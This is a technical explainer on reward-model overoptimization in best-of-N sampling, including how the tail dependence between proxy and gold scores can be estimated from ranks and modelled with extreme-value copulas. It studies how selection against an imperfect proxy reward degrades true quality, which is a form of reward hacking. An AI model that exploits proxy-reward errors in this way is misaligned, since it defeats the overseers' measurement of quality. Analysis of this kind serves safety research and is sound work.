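When answers are either correct or wrong, best-of-N succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyzes this by comparing the upper tails of the two score distributions. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers each follow a normal distribution, with different means and standard deviations. The highest of N draws from a normal distribution is roughly its mean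 plus √(2 log N) standard deviations, so the means matter most when N is small and the standard deviations matter most when N is large.

Best-of-N accuracy rises from N = 1 to N = 2 if a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half the time, which for normal scores means that correct answers have the higher mean (μ_c > μ_w). As N grows, accuracy approaches 1 if correct answers have the wider spread (σ_c > σ_w) and 0 if wrong answers do (σ_c < σ_w). These two comparisons give four possible patterns. Overoptimization occurs when correct answers have the higher mean but wrong answers have the wider spread, so best-of-N helps at first and hurts later. The reverse combination makes best-of-N harmful at first and helpful later.

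Setting the two expected maxima equal gives the crossover

N* = exp[ (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) ].

For answers by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, Yano and colleagues report the scores of a reward model called RAMO. Correct answers had a mean of −2.8 and a variance of 0.49, and wrong answers had a mean of −4 and a variance of 1.4. The standard deviations are 0.70 and 1.18, so

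N* = exp(1.2² / (2 · 0.483²)) ≈ 22.

The crossover N* is larger than the N that gives the best accuracy. If half the answers are correct and scores are exactly normal, these figures give an accuracy that peaks at about 75% near N = 7, is still 71% at N = 22, and falls below the 50% of a random pick only somewhat above N = 200. At N*, accuracy is therefore already declining but still well above that of a random pick, which matters for the paper's stopping rule because the rule is based on N*.

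The assumption that scores are normally distributed is also doubtful here. RAMO's scores for both groups are skewed to the left, so some of the extra variance of wrong answers comes from very low scores, which are never the highest in a sample. Computing the standard deviation from the upper half of each distribution might give a quite different N*.

The same reasoning applies to scores that aren't normally distributed. Gui and colleagues show that the group with the heavier tail dominates at extreme scores. If the tails have the same shape, the group with the wider spread dominates. If the spreads are also equal, the group with higher quality dominates.

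### What lambda and eta show in each case

The same models determine λ and η. Both follow from the probability that an output is in the top share w on both scores. This probability is about λ · w when λ is above 0, and otherwise shrinks roughly like w^(1/η) as w gets smaller.

The clearest case is when quality and error are independent and have power tails with the same index a:

P(R > t) ≈ c_R · t^(−a) and P(X > t) ≈ c_X · t^(−a).

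A sum of two such variables is very large only when one of them is, so P(S > t) ≈ (c_R + c_X) · t^(−a). An extreme score is due to quality with probability c_R/(c_R + c_X), and the output is then also among the best by gold score. Otherwise its quality is ordinary. Hence

λ = c_R / (c_R + c_X).

If a = 3 and errors have the same distribution as quality but on twice the scale, then c_X is 8 times c_R and λ is 1/9.

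If the error has a heavier power tail than quality (index a_X < a_R), an output can be in the top share w on both quality and proxy score in two ways. It can have high quality and, independently, a huge error, with probability about w². Or its quality can be extreme enough to put the proxy score in the top share without a large error, with probability about w^(a_R/a_X). The more likely of the two determines η.

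When quality is bounded and errors are normal, the quality of the highest-scoring outputs approaches the maximum slowly. The quality needed to be in the top share w approaches it much faster, so these outputs almost never reach that threshold. The probability that an output is in the top share w by both score and quality is w² times a factor that grows more slowly than any power of 1/w. This gives λ = 0 and η = 1/2, the same values as for unrelated graders.

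The remaining entries follow in the same way. Bounded quality here means a continuous score with a maximum and no ties at the top.

| Quality | Error | λ | η | Q(u) as u approaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal, independent, correlation ρ between S and R | 0 | (1 + ρ)/2 | Rises without limit |
| Normal | Laplace, independent | 0 | 1/2 | Levels off above the mean |
| Bounded | Normal, independent | 0 | 1/2 | Reaches the maximum |
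| Bounded | Laplace, independent | 0 | 1/2 | Levels off between mean and maximum |
| Normal or bounded | Student-t, independent | 0 | 1/2 | Returns to the mean |
| Power tail, index a_R | Heavier power tail, index a_X < a_R, independent | 0 | The larger of 1/2 and a_X/a_R | Returns to the mean if a_R > a_X + 1; rises without limit if a_R < a_X + 1 |
| Power tail | Power tail with the same index, independent | c_R/(c_R + c_X) | 1 | Rises without limit |
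| Power tail | Lighter tail, independent | 1 | 1 | Rises without limit |
| Bounded | Normal, widest for the worst outputs | 0 | σ_best²/(σ_best² + σ_worst²), below 1/2 | Falls to the minimum |

Of the four rows with λ = 0 and η = 1/2, Q reaches the maximum in one, levels off in two and returns to the mean in the other. An estimate of η near 1/2 therefore doesn't show that a high proxy score has stopped predicting quality. An estimate clearly below 1/2 is more worrying, because it means the best outputs are underrepresented among the top scores. For example, η is 0.2 if errors are twice as wide for the worst outputs as for the best.

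An η above 1/2 doesn't guarantee that an extreme proxy score predicts quality either. With a_X = 3 and a_R = 5, η is 0.6, but average quality still returns to its mean as the score increases. With a_R = 3.5 instead, average quality rises without limit even though λ is 0, because almost all high-scoring outputs are ordinary but a few are good enough to raise the average. Whether such a proxy is useful depends on whether one cares about the average or the typical result.

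### Why light-tailed reward models might still overoptimize

In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, gold scores rose and then fell. Their formula for normally distributed errors cannot produce a fall, so they concluded that the errors must not be normal or that something besides noise was involved. They mainly attribute the fall to the reward model failing outside its training distribution. If longer answers were always better in the training data, a reward model may learn to favor length without limit, and selection then finds answers that are too long.

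Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found both consistent with light tails. By their theorems, independent light-tailed error should not cause overoptimization in the limit. They therefore think that error and quality are dependent, perhaps because high-error outputs activate reward-model features associated with low quality. Alternatively, they note that a stronger search might find heavy tails in open reward models, or that OpenAI's models might have heavier-tailed errors.

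These explanations are compatible because Gao and colleagues describe a cause and Kwa and colleagues describe its statistical effect. In the length example, once answers are too long, each added paragraph raises the error and lowers quality, so a failure outside the training distribution makes error and quality dependent.

But overoptimization with light-tailed error doesn't prove that the error depends on quality, because the theorems only concern the limit. Suppose errors are normal and independent of quality, with a standard deviation of 1 for 99% of outputs and 10 for the other 1%. This error is light-tailed. If half the answers are correct (R = 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones), the chance that an answer is correct is 93% at a score of 3.5 and 51% at a score of 6. The chance eventually rises again, but it doesn't return to 93% until the score reaches about 270. Best-of-N accuracy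 falls to about 55% by N = 1000, and no feasible N would show the recovery. A reward model that is occasionally erratic, on good and bad answers alike, could be overoptimized in this way.

If the gold score falls below its starting level, error and quality must be dependent, because independent error can never make best-of-N worse than a random pick. The parabola that Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-N eventually drops below that level. If the fit holds that far, independent error cannot fully explain the decline.

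The remedy also depends on the cause. If the problem is unfamiliar outputs, fresh human labels on those outputs should help. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a newly trained reward model for each, would raise the final gold score by β · d · log k, where β and d are as in their fitted curve for reinforcement learning. This assumes the curve's coefficients stay the same in every round. More rounds would not reduce the loss from ordinary noise, which they associate with the other coefficient, α.

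## How is tail dependence estimated from the ranks of scored outputs?

The models above derive λ, η and the calibration curve Q from the distribution of a proxy's errors, which nobody knows in practice. A developer has only a table of scores, with one row per output and one column per grader. The ranks of those scores are enough to estimate λ and η, and combining the ranks with the gold scores also gives the best-of-N curve.

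### From two columns of scores to a joint count

Suppose a developer has 2,000 scored outputs, 40 for each of 50 prompts. Within each prompt, the developer ranks the proxy scores and the gold scores separately, from 1 for the lowest to 40 for the highest. Tied scores need a separate rule. The top 5% are the two highest-ranked outputs for each prompt, which makes 100 outputs by proxy score and 100 by gold score. If 38 outputs are on both lists, the estimate of χ(0.95) is 38/100, or 0.38. If the two scores were unrelated, about 5 outputs would be on both lists.

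Statisticians usually write this count in terms of the empirical copula, Ĉ(u, v), the share of outputs with a proxy quantile of at most u and a gold quantile of at most v. Here 2,000 − 100 − 100 + 38 = 1,838 outputs lie below the top 5% on both scores, so Ĉ(0.95, 0.95) = 0.919. Putting this value into the formula for χ(u) gives 0.38 again.

Fitting a distribution to each column and computing quantiles from the fit is riskier than using ranks, which assume no particular distribution of scores. Frahm and colleagues drew 3,000 pairs with heavy-tailed scores and strong dependence in the upper tail. When they computed quantiles as if the scores were normal, that dependence almost disappeared from their plot.

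The two lists can differ in length. *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence* (Kiriliouk, Segers and Warchoł, 2014) describes the tail copula, a function that generalizes λ by allowing a different threshold for each variable. For example, a developer who would accept any answer in the gold top 10% can count how many of the proxy's top 5% fall there.

### Three estimators of lambda

Getting from χ(0.95) to λ requires some assumption about what happens beyond the threshold. Frahm and colleagues compare three estimators that work from ranks. The secant estimator is

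λ̂ = 2 − (1 − Ĉ(u, u)) / (1 − u).

This is the joint count divided by the number of outputs above the threshold, or 0.38 in the example. It amounts to assuming that χ(u) has already reached its limit. The logarithmic estimator uses the same count differently:

λ̂ = 2 − log Ĉ(u, u) / log u.

It gives 0.35 here. The third estimator, named CFG after Capéraà, Fougères and Genest, has no threshold. For each output, with proxy quantile u and gold quantile v, it takes the ratio

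q = √(log(1/u) · log(1/v)) / (2 · log(1/max(u, v))),

and then

λ̂ = 2 − 2 · exp(average of log q over all outputs).

If the graders agree perfectly, u = v for every output, so q is always 1/2 and the estimate is 1. If they are unrelated, the numerator and denominator have the same average logarithm, so the estimate is near 0. The estimate is steady because it uses every output, but the formula is valid only if the data follow an extreme-value copula, in which ordinary outputs provide information about the extremes.

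All three estimators do well on perfectly dependent data, and on independent data the secant estimator is off by only 1 − u. Correlated scores with λ = 0 are much harder. Frahm and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets at each of several sample sizes, from one distribution with λ = 0 and another with λ = 0.44, both with the same overall rank correlation. They used an automatic rule to look for a range of thresholds over which the secant and logarithmic estimates were stable. The last four columns give the average estimates.

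| Estimator | Unrelated graders | Perfect agreement | λ = 0, n = 250 | λ = 0, n = 5,000 | λ = 0.44, n = 250 | λ = 0.44, n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secant | 1 − u | 1 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Logarithmic | 0 | 1 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| CFG | 0 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

When λ was 0, every method reported substantial tail dependence. CFG was the worst. Its average did not improve with more data, but its standard deviation shrank to 0.01 at n = 5,000, so a developer would have seen a narrow interval around a wrong answer. CFG and the logarithmic estimator performed well on an asymmetric copula, in which swapping the two variables changes the joint distribution. The secant estimator averaged 0.50 on that copula at n = 250, when the true value was 0.44. Proxy and gold scores may well be asymmetric too, since a proxy can overrate bad answers without underrating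 good ones.

Garcin and Nicolas (2023), in *Nonparametric estimator of the tail dependence coefficient*, derive the mean squared error of the secant estimator at a fixed threshold. It is approximately

σ²(u) / (n(1 − u)²) + (χ(u) − λ)²,

where σ²(u) depends on the copula. The first term, the variance, shrinks as n grows. The second, the squared bias, does not contain n at all, so scoring more outputs removes it only if the threshold rises too.

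In the running example, this bias could account for the whole estimate of 0.38. A normal pair with correlation 0.7 has λ = 0 but χ(0.95) = 0.39, and an extreme-value copula with λ = 0.35 produces almost exactly the same count. A developer should therefore report 0.38 as an estimate of χ(0.95) rather than λ.

Trying every threshold may not resolve the ambiguity. Frahm and colleagues drew 2,000 pairs from a mixture of two normal distributions, for which λ is 0, and 2,000 from a copula with λ = 0.64. The logarithmic estimates for the two samples were nearly the same at every threshold.

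### Estimating eta from the smaller of each pair

The residual tail index η describes how fast the joint count shrinks as the threshold rises. Ledford and Tawn proposed estimating it by reducing each pair of scores to a single number. Draisma, Drees and colleagues (2004) worked out the statistical properties of a rank-based version in *Bivariate tail estimation*.

Their method first converts each quantile u to 1/(1 − u), known as the unit Pareto scale. The top 10% then starts at 10 and the top 1% at 100, for both graders. Each output keeps the smaller of its two values:

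T = min(1/(1 − u), 1/(1 − v)).

T exceeds t only if the output is in the top 1/t on both scores, so by the definition of η

P(T > t) ≈ L · t^(−1/η).

The minimum therefore has a power tail, and η measures how heavy that tail is. Above a high threshold, the excess of log T over the log of the threshold is roughly exponential with mean η. The Hill estimator averages these excesses over the k largest minima:

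η̂ = (1/k) · Σ log(T_(i) / T_(k+1)), for i from 1 to k,

where T_(1) is the largest minimum, T_(2) the next largest, and so on.

The two invented pools of eight show the arithmetic. In the first pool, output H has the highest proxy rank, which gives 9 on the Pareto scale, but its gold rank of 4 gives only 1.8, so its minimum is 1.8. The largest minima are 4.5, 3 and 2.25, from outputs G, F and E, and the next is 1.8. With k = 3,

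η̂ = (log(4.5/1.8) + log(3/1.8) + log(2.25/1.8)) / 3 = 0.55.

In the second pool, H is best on both scores, so its minimum is 9. The three largest minima are 9, 4.5 and 3, the next is again 1.8, and η̂ is 1.01. Three values are far too few for a reliable estimate (η itself cannot exceed 1), but the example shows how one overrated answer at the top lowers η̂.

Ranks within small pools are too coarse for this method. With 40 candidates per prompt, only two values on the Pareto scale, 20.5 and 41, lie in the top 5%. Estimating η reliably requires pools closer in size to the 12,500 answers per prompt that Coste and colleagues scored.

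Draisma and colleagues also analyze a maximum-likelihood estimator, which fits a generalized Pareto distribution to the largest minima. When λ is 0, its standard error is (1 + η)/√k, compared with η/√k for the Hill estimator, so it is three times as large at η = 1/2. Both formulas assume independent outputs and a threshold high enough for the bias to be negligible.

The bias is often large enough to matter because the factor L in the power law also changes with the threshold. The normal pair with ρ = 0.8 has η = 0.9, but between the top tenth and the top thousandth its joint probabilities fall as if η were about 0.86. For normal pairs, this gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/log t, so even a much higher threshold removes little of it.

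Bias-corrected estimators model the departure from an exact power law. Ferreira (2016), in *Estimating the Coefficient of Asymptotic Tail Independence*, tested a corrected Hill estimator. With the rate at which the departure fades fixed at the value that worked best overall in those simulations, it becomes

corrected η̂ = η̂ · (1 − b · k / (2n)),

where b, estimated from the data, measures the size of the departure. The correction disappears as k/n goes to 0, since very high thresholds need none. It generally reduced the error, most of all in cases near the boundary between λ = 0 and λ above 0. For two copulas with η = 1/2, the ordinary Hill estimator was slightly better.

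Every method that Ferreira tried had trouble with weak tail dependence, where λ was 0.10 or 0.14 and η was therefore 1. A proxy is thus especially easy to misclassify when its link to quality is weak but persists at the most extreme scores.

A few unusual outputs can also distort η̂. Dutang, Goegebeur and Guillou (2014), in *Robust and bias-corrected estimation of the coefficient of tail dependence*, address this together with the bias. For T above a threshold t, they fit the extended Pareto distribution,

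P(T > z·t | T > t) ≈ [z(1 + δ − δ·z^(−τ))]^(−1/η),

where δ is the size of the departure from a power law and τ the rate at which it fades. Their fitting method gives less weight to outputs that the fitted distribution makes improbable. In simulations with 100 pairs, they added one or two that were higher than all the others on both variables. This damaged the maximum-likelihood fit much more than the robust one. Without such outliers, maximum likelihood was slightly better. In both cases, correcting the bias made the estimate less sensitive to k. The theory behind the method excludes η = 1, however, so it cannot serve to test for tail dependence.

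The minimum hides which grader was responsible when an output is extreme on only one score. Kiriliouk and colleagues use a ratio that keeps this information. With proxy and gold scores on the Pareto scale, it is

proxy value / (proxy value + gold value),

computed only for outputs where the sum is large. Ratios near 1/2 mean that both graders put the output at the top. Ratios near 1 pick out the answers that only the proxy ranks at the top, which are the ones to read when looking for overoptimization. Output H in the first pool has a ratio of 0.83.

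### Testing whether lambda is zero

Frahm and colleagues conclude from their simulations that tail dependence must be tested for before λ is estimated. Comparing the joint count of 38 with the 5 expected from unrelated graders rejects independence, but it doesn't establish tail dependence, because correlated normal scores are also dependent and their λ is 0.

Draisma and colleagues test the hypothesis that η = 1, which in their setting includes every case with λ above 0, and conclude that λ is 0 if η̂ is too far below 1. Poon and colleagues used the same logic when they checked χ̄ before λ. Taking λ = 0 as the hypothesis to reject is difficult because η can be arbitrarily close to 1 even when λ is 0. For example, a normal pair with correlation 0.999 is asymptotically independent, yet it looks almost perfectly coupled at any threshold a developer could reach.

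The test needs the standard error of η̂ when η is 1. For the Hill estimator it is

√[(1 − λ)(1 − 2λ·c_S·c_R) / k],

where c_S and c_R describe how quickly the joint count responds when one moves only the proxy threshold or only the gold threshold. Draisma and colleagues estimate both from the ranks. They sum to 1 when η is 1, and each is 1/2 if the two graders play symmetrical roles. The estimate of λ in this formula is (k/n)·T_(k+1), which is simply the secant estimate at the threshold where T_(k+1) lies.

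Suppose the 38 joint exceedances came from one pool of 2,000 independent answers instead of 50 small pools. With k = 38, λ̂ = 0.38 and c_S = c_R = 1/2, the standard error is 0.115. A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects η = 1 only if η̂ is below 1 − 1.645 × 0.115, which is 0.81. At this exceedance threshold, a normal pair with correlation 0.7 produces estimates centered near 0.81, so about half the time the test would fail to detect that the pair's λ is 0.

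Rejecting η = 1 is evidence that coupling eventually disappears, provided that the power law already holds above the threshold. Failing to reject it is weak evidence of permanent coupling, particularly when k is small, because it shows only that the data are compatible with λ above 0.

### The best-of-N curve from the same table

Estimating the best-of-N curve requires the proxy ranks and the gold scores in their own units. Let r_j be the mean gold score of the answers with proxy rank j, averaged over prompts. The estimate for best-of-N is

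Ŵ(N) = Σ r_j · C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(K, N), for j from N to K.

Each binomial weight is the probability that the answer at that rank has the highest score in a random subset of size N. Gui and colleagues note that the estimate is unbiased for every N up to the pool size K, because N answers picked at random from K independent draws are themselves N independent draws.

The top-m tail excess uses equal weights instead. It is the mean gold score of the m highest-ranked answers minus the mean over all K. Gui and colleagues used m = 4 with pools of 32, which covers the top eighth of the ranking. The first invented pool shows how both calculations draw on one column:

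| Proxy rank j | Gold score r_j | Weight, N = 1 | Weight, N = 3 | Weight, N = 8 | Weight, top-2 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.125 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5.1 | 0.125 | 0.054 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 5.8 | 0.125 | 0.107 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 6.6 | 0.125 | 0.179 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 7.4 | 0.125 | 0.268 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 4.2 | 0.125 | 0.375 | 1 | 0.5 |
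| Weighted mean | | 4.69 | 5.69 | 4.20 | 5.80 |

The top-2 excess is 5.80 − 4.69, or +1.11, but the top-1 excess is 4.20 − 4.69, or −0.49. A developer who checked only the top-2 excess would miss that the highest-scored answer is worse than average. As with the continuous version, best-of-N is sure to beat a random pick only if the excess is positive for every m.

The highest-ranked answer always has weight N/K. With K = 40 candidates, its weight is 1/4 at N = 10 and 1 at N = 40, where the estimate depends on a single answer per prompt. The right-hand end of a measured best-of-N curve is therefore usually its least reliable part, and the table has no estimates beyond N = K.

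Gui and colleagues also give a finite-pool version of their formula for the value of one more sample:

Ŵ(N + 1) − Ŵ(N) = Σ (r_(j+1) − r_j) · C(j, N)(K − j) / (C(K, N)(K − N)), for j from N to K − 1.

The weight on each step is the counterpart of u^N·(1 − u) in the continuous formula.

### An interval from resampling whole prompts

Answers to the same prompt are not independent evidence about a proxy, because a proxy that is inaccurate on one kind of question may misrank several answers to that question. Suppose the 38 joint exceedances in the running example come from 24 of the 50 prompts, with 10 prompts having one each and 14 having two.

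In the prompt-level bootstrap, the developer draws 50 prompts at random from the 50, with replacement, and keeps all 40 answers to each. The developer then adds up the joint counts, divides by 100, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results runs from about 0.26 to 0.50. Treating the 100 outputs in the proxy's top 5% as independent would give a narrower interval, 0.28 to 0.48.

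Resampling individual answers would also be a mistake because it would put copies of the same answer into a pool, which creates ties and changes the ranks. Resampling whole prompts leaves the ranks within each pool unchanged.

This interval is for χ(0.95), on prompts like those in the sample. It does not account for the gap between χ(0.95) and λ, so λ could still be 0 even though the interval lies far above 0. The logarithmic estimator gives an interval of 0.23 to 0.48 on the same resamples, but this depends on the same untested assumption about higher thresholds.

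The same resamples give intervals for the best-of-N curve and the tail excess. For each resample, the developer recomputes r_j from the selected prompts and applies the same weights. A claim of overoptimization needs more care because the developer measures the drop in estimated gold score from the N where it is highest to the largest N, and picking the highest point on a noisy curve exaggerates the drop.

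Gui and colleagues correct for this with simultaneous intervals. In each of 2,000 resamples, they compute the drop from every candidate N to the largest N, measure how many standard errors each drop is from its original estimate, and record the largest deviation. The 95th percentile of the recorded deviations replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96, so the interval remains valid whichever N turned out to be the peak. They count a decline as real only if the whole interval for the drop lies above zero.

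## What do extreme-value copulas add, and what do they assume?

Extreme-value copulas supply the assumption a developer needs to extrapolate from χ(u) at a reachable threshold to λ. This assumption comes from a theorem about maxima. If a developer draws many batches of N outputs and records the highest proxy score and the highest gold score in each batch, the copula of these maxima often approaches a limit as N grows. The possible limits have a simple form, so a developer can fit one to batches of moderate size and extrapolate to larger ones.

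### From batches of outputs to a limit copula

Let C be the copula of single outputs. The two maxima of a batch both fall below given levels only if all N outputs do, so the copula of the maxima is

C_N(u, v) = C(u^(1/N), v^(1/N))^N.

If C_N approaches a limit as N grows, that limit is an extreme-value copula. In their survey *Extreme-Value Copulas*, Gudendorf and Segers (2009) explain that these are exactly the copulas that stay the same when one takes maxima over further batches. If C_N has reached its limit by batches of a thousand, batches of a million have the same copula, which makes extrapolation possible.

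For two graders, a single curve determines the whole copula. It is the Pickands dependence function A:

C(u, v) = (uv)^A(t), with t = log v / log(uv).

A must be convex and lie between max(t, 1 − t) and 1, and every such curve gives a valid copula. The maxima are independent if A equals the upper bound everywhere and perfectly dependent if it equals the lower bound everywhere.

A also describes the top single outputs. The probability that an output is in the top x by proxy score and the top y by gold score, for small x and y, is about

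(x + y)(1 − A(t)), with t = y/(x + y).

Setting x = y and dividing by x gives

λ = 2 − 2A(1/2).

The rest of the curve covers unequal thresholds, about which λ gives no information.

### Three symmetric families and an asymmetric one

Developers would usually fit a family with one or a few parameters. In the Hüsler–Reiss row, Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

| Family | A(t) | λ | Unrelated | Perfect agreement |
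|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel | (t^θ + (1−t)^θ)^(1/θ) | 2 − 2^(1/θ) | θ = 1 | θ → ∞ |
| Galambos | 1 − (t^(−θ) + (1−t)^(−θ))^(−1/θ) | 2^(−1/θ) | θ → 0 | θ → ∞ |
| Hüsler–Reiss | (1−t)·Φ(κ + log((1−t)/t)/(2κ)) + t·Φ(κ + log(t/(1−t))/(2κ)) | 2 − 2Φ(κ) | κ → ∞ | κ → 0 |
| Asymmetric Gumbel | (1−a)(1−t) + (1−b)t + ((a(1−t))^θ + (bt)^θ)^(1/θ) | a + b − (a^θ + b^θ)^(1/θ) | θ = 1, or a or b = 0 | a = b = 1, θ → ∞ |

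For the Gumbel family with θ = 2, A(1/2) is 0.707 and λ is 0.59. The other two symmetric families give nearly the same results at unequal thresholds when set to the same λ. The share of the proxy's top 1% that falls in the gold top 3% is 84% under Gumbel, 85% under Galambos and 86% under Hüsler–Reiss.

Asymmetry makes a much larger difference. In the asymmetric Gumbel family, a is roughly the share of extreme proxy scores that are related to quality, and b is roughly the share of extreme gold scores that the proxy can detect. A proxy that gives high scores to nearly all excellent answers, but also to many others, has a large b and a small a. With a = 0.25, b = 0.9 and θ = 5, about 91% of the answers in the gold top 1% are in the proxy's top 10%, but only 32% of those in the proxy's top 1% are in the gold top 10%.

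Swapping the two graders swaps these percentages and leaves λ at 0.25. The first proxy is good for discarding weak answers but poor for picking the best one. After the swap, best-of-N works well. A symmetric family fitted to either proxy would give the same figure for both directions and so would not show this difference.

### Two winners in one batch

The highest proxy score and the highest gold score in a batch can belong to different outputs. In the first invented pool of eight, output H has the highest proxy score, 4.8, and output G has the highest gold score, 7.4. Best-of-8 returns H, whose gold score is 4.2. The limit theorem describes the pair of maxima, (4.8, 7.4), rather than the scores of the output the user receives, (4.8, 4.2).

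Statisticians call the gold score of the proxy's pick the concomitant of the maximum. Ledford and Tawn (1998), in *Concomitant tail behaviour for extremes*, derived its limiting distribution separately, along with the limiting probability that the same observation has both the highest proxy score and the highest gold score. The limit copula leaves out much of what matters about the pick. In the earlier example with λ = 0.3, 30% of the proxy's top 1% were excellent outputs and 70% were among the worst. If those 70% were average instead, the limit copula would be the same, because neither average nor terrible outputs affect the highest gold score in a large batch.

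What the limit copula does give is how often the two winners are the same output. Dombry, Ribatet and Stoev (2015), in *Probabilities of concurrent extremes*, studied this for weather stations, asking whether the highest readings at two places came from the same day. For outputs, the probability is

p_N = N · E[C(U, V)^(N−1)],

because an output with quantiles U and V wins on both scores if the other N − 1 outputs are below it on both. Dombry and colleagues proved that p_N converges if the copula of the maxima does, and that the limit is the Kendall's τ of the limit copula. Kendall's τ is the chance that two random pairs are in the same order on both scores, minus the chance that they are in opposite orders.

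For the Gumbel family, τ = 1 − 1/θ, so with θ = 2 the two graders pick the same output in half of all large batches. This probability is lower than λ = 0.59 because an output can exceed both thresholds without having the highest value of both scores. In general, Dombry and colleagues show that the probability of picking the same output lies between λ/2 and λ.

The τ in this result is calculated between the maxima and can differ greatly from the τ for single outputs. Two jointly normal variables with ρ = 0.8 have τ = 0.59, but their maxima become independent in the limit of large N, so p_N falls to 0.

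The probability also doesn't show how bad the proxy's pick is when it differs from the gold winner. It is the same for the asymmetric proxy and its swapped version, although the first often picks an ordinary output and the second usually picks one that is nearly the best. With the symmetric Gumbel copula and θ = 2, a miss is usually mild. An output exactly at the proxy's top 0.1% mark has a 29% chance of being in the gold top 0.1%, but a 90% chance of being in the gold top 1%.

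A developer can estimate p_N from a single pool by counting, for each output, how many others are below it on both scores. If that count is m, the output ranks first on both scores in C(m, N−1) of the subsets of size N, where C is the binomial coefficient. The two invented pools both have p_2 = 0.86. In the first, p_N falls to 0.68 at N = 3 and 0 at N = 8. In the second, it rises to 0.89 at N = 3 and 1 at N = 8.

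### Coupling that vanishes further out

An extreme-value copula with λ = 0 must have A(1/2) = 1. Since A is convex, never exceeds 1, and equals 1 at both ends, it must then equal 1 everywhere, which is exact independence. An extreme-value copula can therefore describe only graders whose extremes are unrelated or graders that stay coupled however high the threshold. Normal pairs with ρ between 0 and 1 fit neither case, because their χ(u) is well above chance at every threshold but slowly declines to 0.

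A developer who fits an extreme-value copula to such data will get a positive λ from the leftover dependence. For the normal pair with ρ = 0.8, χ(0.99) is 0.38. A Gumbel copula with θ = 1.44 matches this value and predicts 0.38 at every stricter threshold, but the true value falls to 0.19 in the top 1 in 10,000. The same fit predicts that the graders will agree on the winner in 30% of batches, regardless of batch size.

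Hüsler and Reiss found a better approximation for normal pairs with high correlation, which Gudendorf and Segers describe. It lets the parameter of their copula change with batch size:

κ² = (1 − ρ) · log N.

With ρ = 0.8, this gives λ = 0.34 for N = 100, 0.24 for N = 1,000 and 0.17 for N = 10,000. These values are only slightly below the exact χ(u) at u = 1 − 1/N. The approximation also implies that the graders pick the same winner in about 19% of batches of 1,000. If the fitted κ keeps rising with batch size, λ may therefore be 0.

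Researchers who model weather extremes have repeatedly run into this problem. *Modeling of spatial extremes in environmental data science* (2024) argues that models built on the limit for maxima are too rigid for most environmental data and tend to overestimate the risk of very large joint extremes. In *Spatial Extremes at Scale* (2026), a study of surface temperatures in the United States, winter data showed lasting dependence, while estimates for summer and fall pointed to λ = 0 or were close to the boundary, so neither assumption would have suited the whole year. Only testing can show whether reward models behave more like the winter or the summer data.

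A second restriction is more serious for anyone looking for overoptimization. Gudendorf and Segers note that under an extreme-value copula, a higher value of one variable always shifts the distribution of the other upward or leaves it unchanged. If a developer fits such a copula to individual outputs, the fitted calibration curve Q can never fall, so the model rules out overoptimization regardless of the data. Fitting only the batch maxima avoids this, but gives little information about the gold score of the output with the highest proxy score.

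The assumption can be tested. If single outputs already follow an extreme-value copula, a formula in the same survey for the distribution of C(U, V) implies

p_N = τ + (1 − τ)/N.

For p_2 = 0.86, this gives p_3 = 0.81, compared with 0.68 and 0.89 in the two invented pools. Eight outputs are far too few to reject the model, but with thousands, it would be evidence against the model if the measured p_N kept dropping below this curve. *New estimators of the Pickands dependence function* (2011) develops a formal test based on the distance between the data's copula and the closest extreme-value copula. Passing either test on ordinary outputs is weak evidence about the far tail, because most of those outputs lie outside it.

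### How much a correct model helps, and how much a wrong one hurts

Frahm and colleagues also compared the rank-based estimators with fully specified copulas in their simulations, at sample sizes of 250, 1,000 and 5,000. The table below gives the root-mean-square error of the estimated λ in three cases. In the first, they fitted a Student-t copula to data from a bivariate t-distribution, so the model was correct. In the second, they fitted a Gumbel copula to data from a different symmetric copula. The true λ was 0.44 in both. In the third, they fitted a t copula to data with λ = 0.

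| Method | Correct model, n = 250 | Correct model, n = 5,000 | Wrong model, n = 250 | Wrong model, n = 5,000 | λ = 0, n = 250 | λ = 0, n = 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted copula | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.066 | 0.050 | 0.181 | 0.175 |
| CFG | 0.047 | 0.015 | 0.066 | 0.048 | 0.358 | 0.357 |
| Logarithmic | 0.086 | 0.039 | 0.082 | 0.029 | 0.325 | 0.260 |
| Secant | 0.085 | 0.044 | 0.091 | 0.061 | 0.378 | 0.257 |

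(The columns for correct and wrong models refer to the fitted copula; the other three methods do not use it.)

When the model was correct, the fitted copula had about the same error at n = 250 as the secant estimator had at n = 5,000. With the wrong model, its average estimate stayed at 0.39 at every sample size, while its standard deviation shrank to 0.01 by n = 5,000, which put the average five standard deviations from the true value.

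In the second case, the Gumbel copula is the correct limit for batch maxima, with the right λ, but the estimate was wrong because Frahm and colleagues fitted the copula to all the outputs, most of which were not extreme. CFG, which also uses all the outputs, had almost the same error. By n = 5,000, the logarithmic estimator, which uses only the data around a high threshold, had become more accurate than both.

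Fitting to batch maxima instead reduces this bias but leaves fewer data points. When Frahm and colleagues split 1,000 pairs into batches of ten and used the 100 maxima, the logarithmic estimates became less biased but more variable. The third case shows that more data cannot correct for an unsuitable model. The t copula did better there than the rank-based methods, but its estimates of λ still averaged 0.17 at n = 5,000.

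### Conditioning on a high proxy score

Best-of-N selects outputs with extreme proxy scores, regardless of their gold scores. *A conditional approach for multivariate extreme values* (Heffernan and Tawn, 2004) models this situation, in which one variable is extreme and the other need not be. The method does not assume in advance whether λ is 0.

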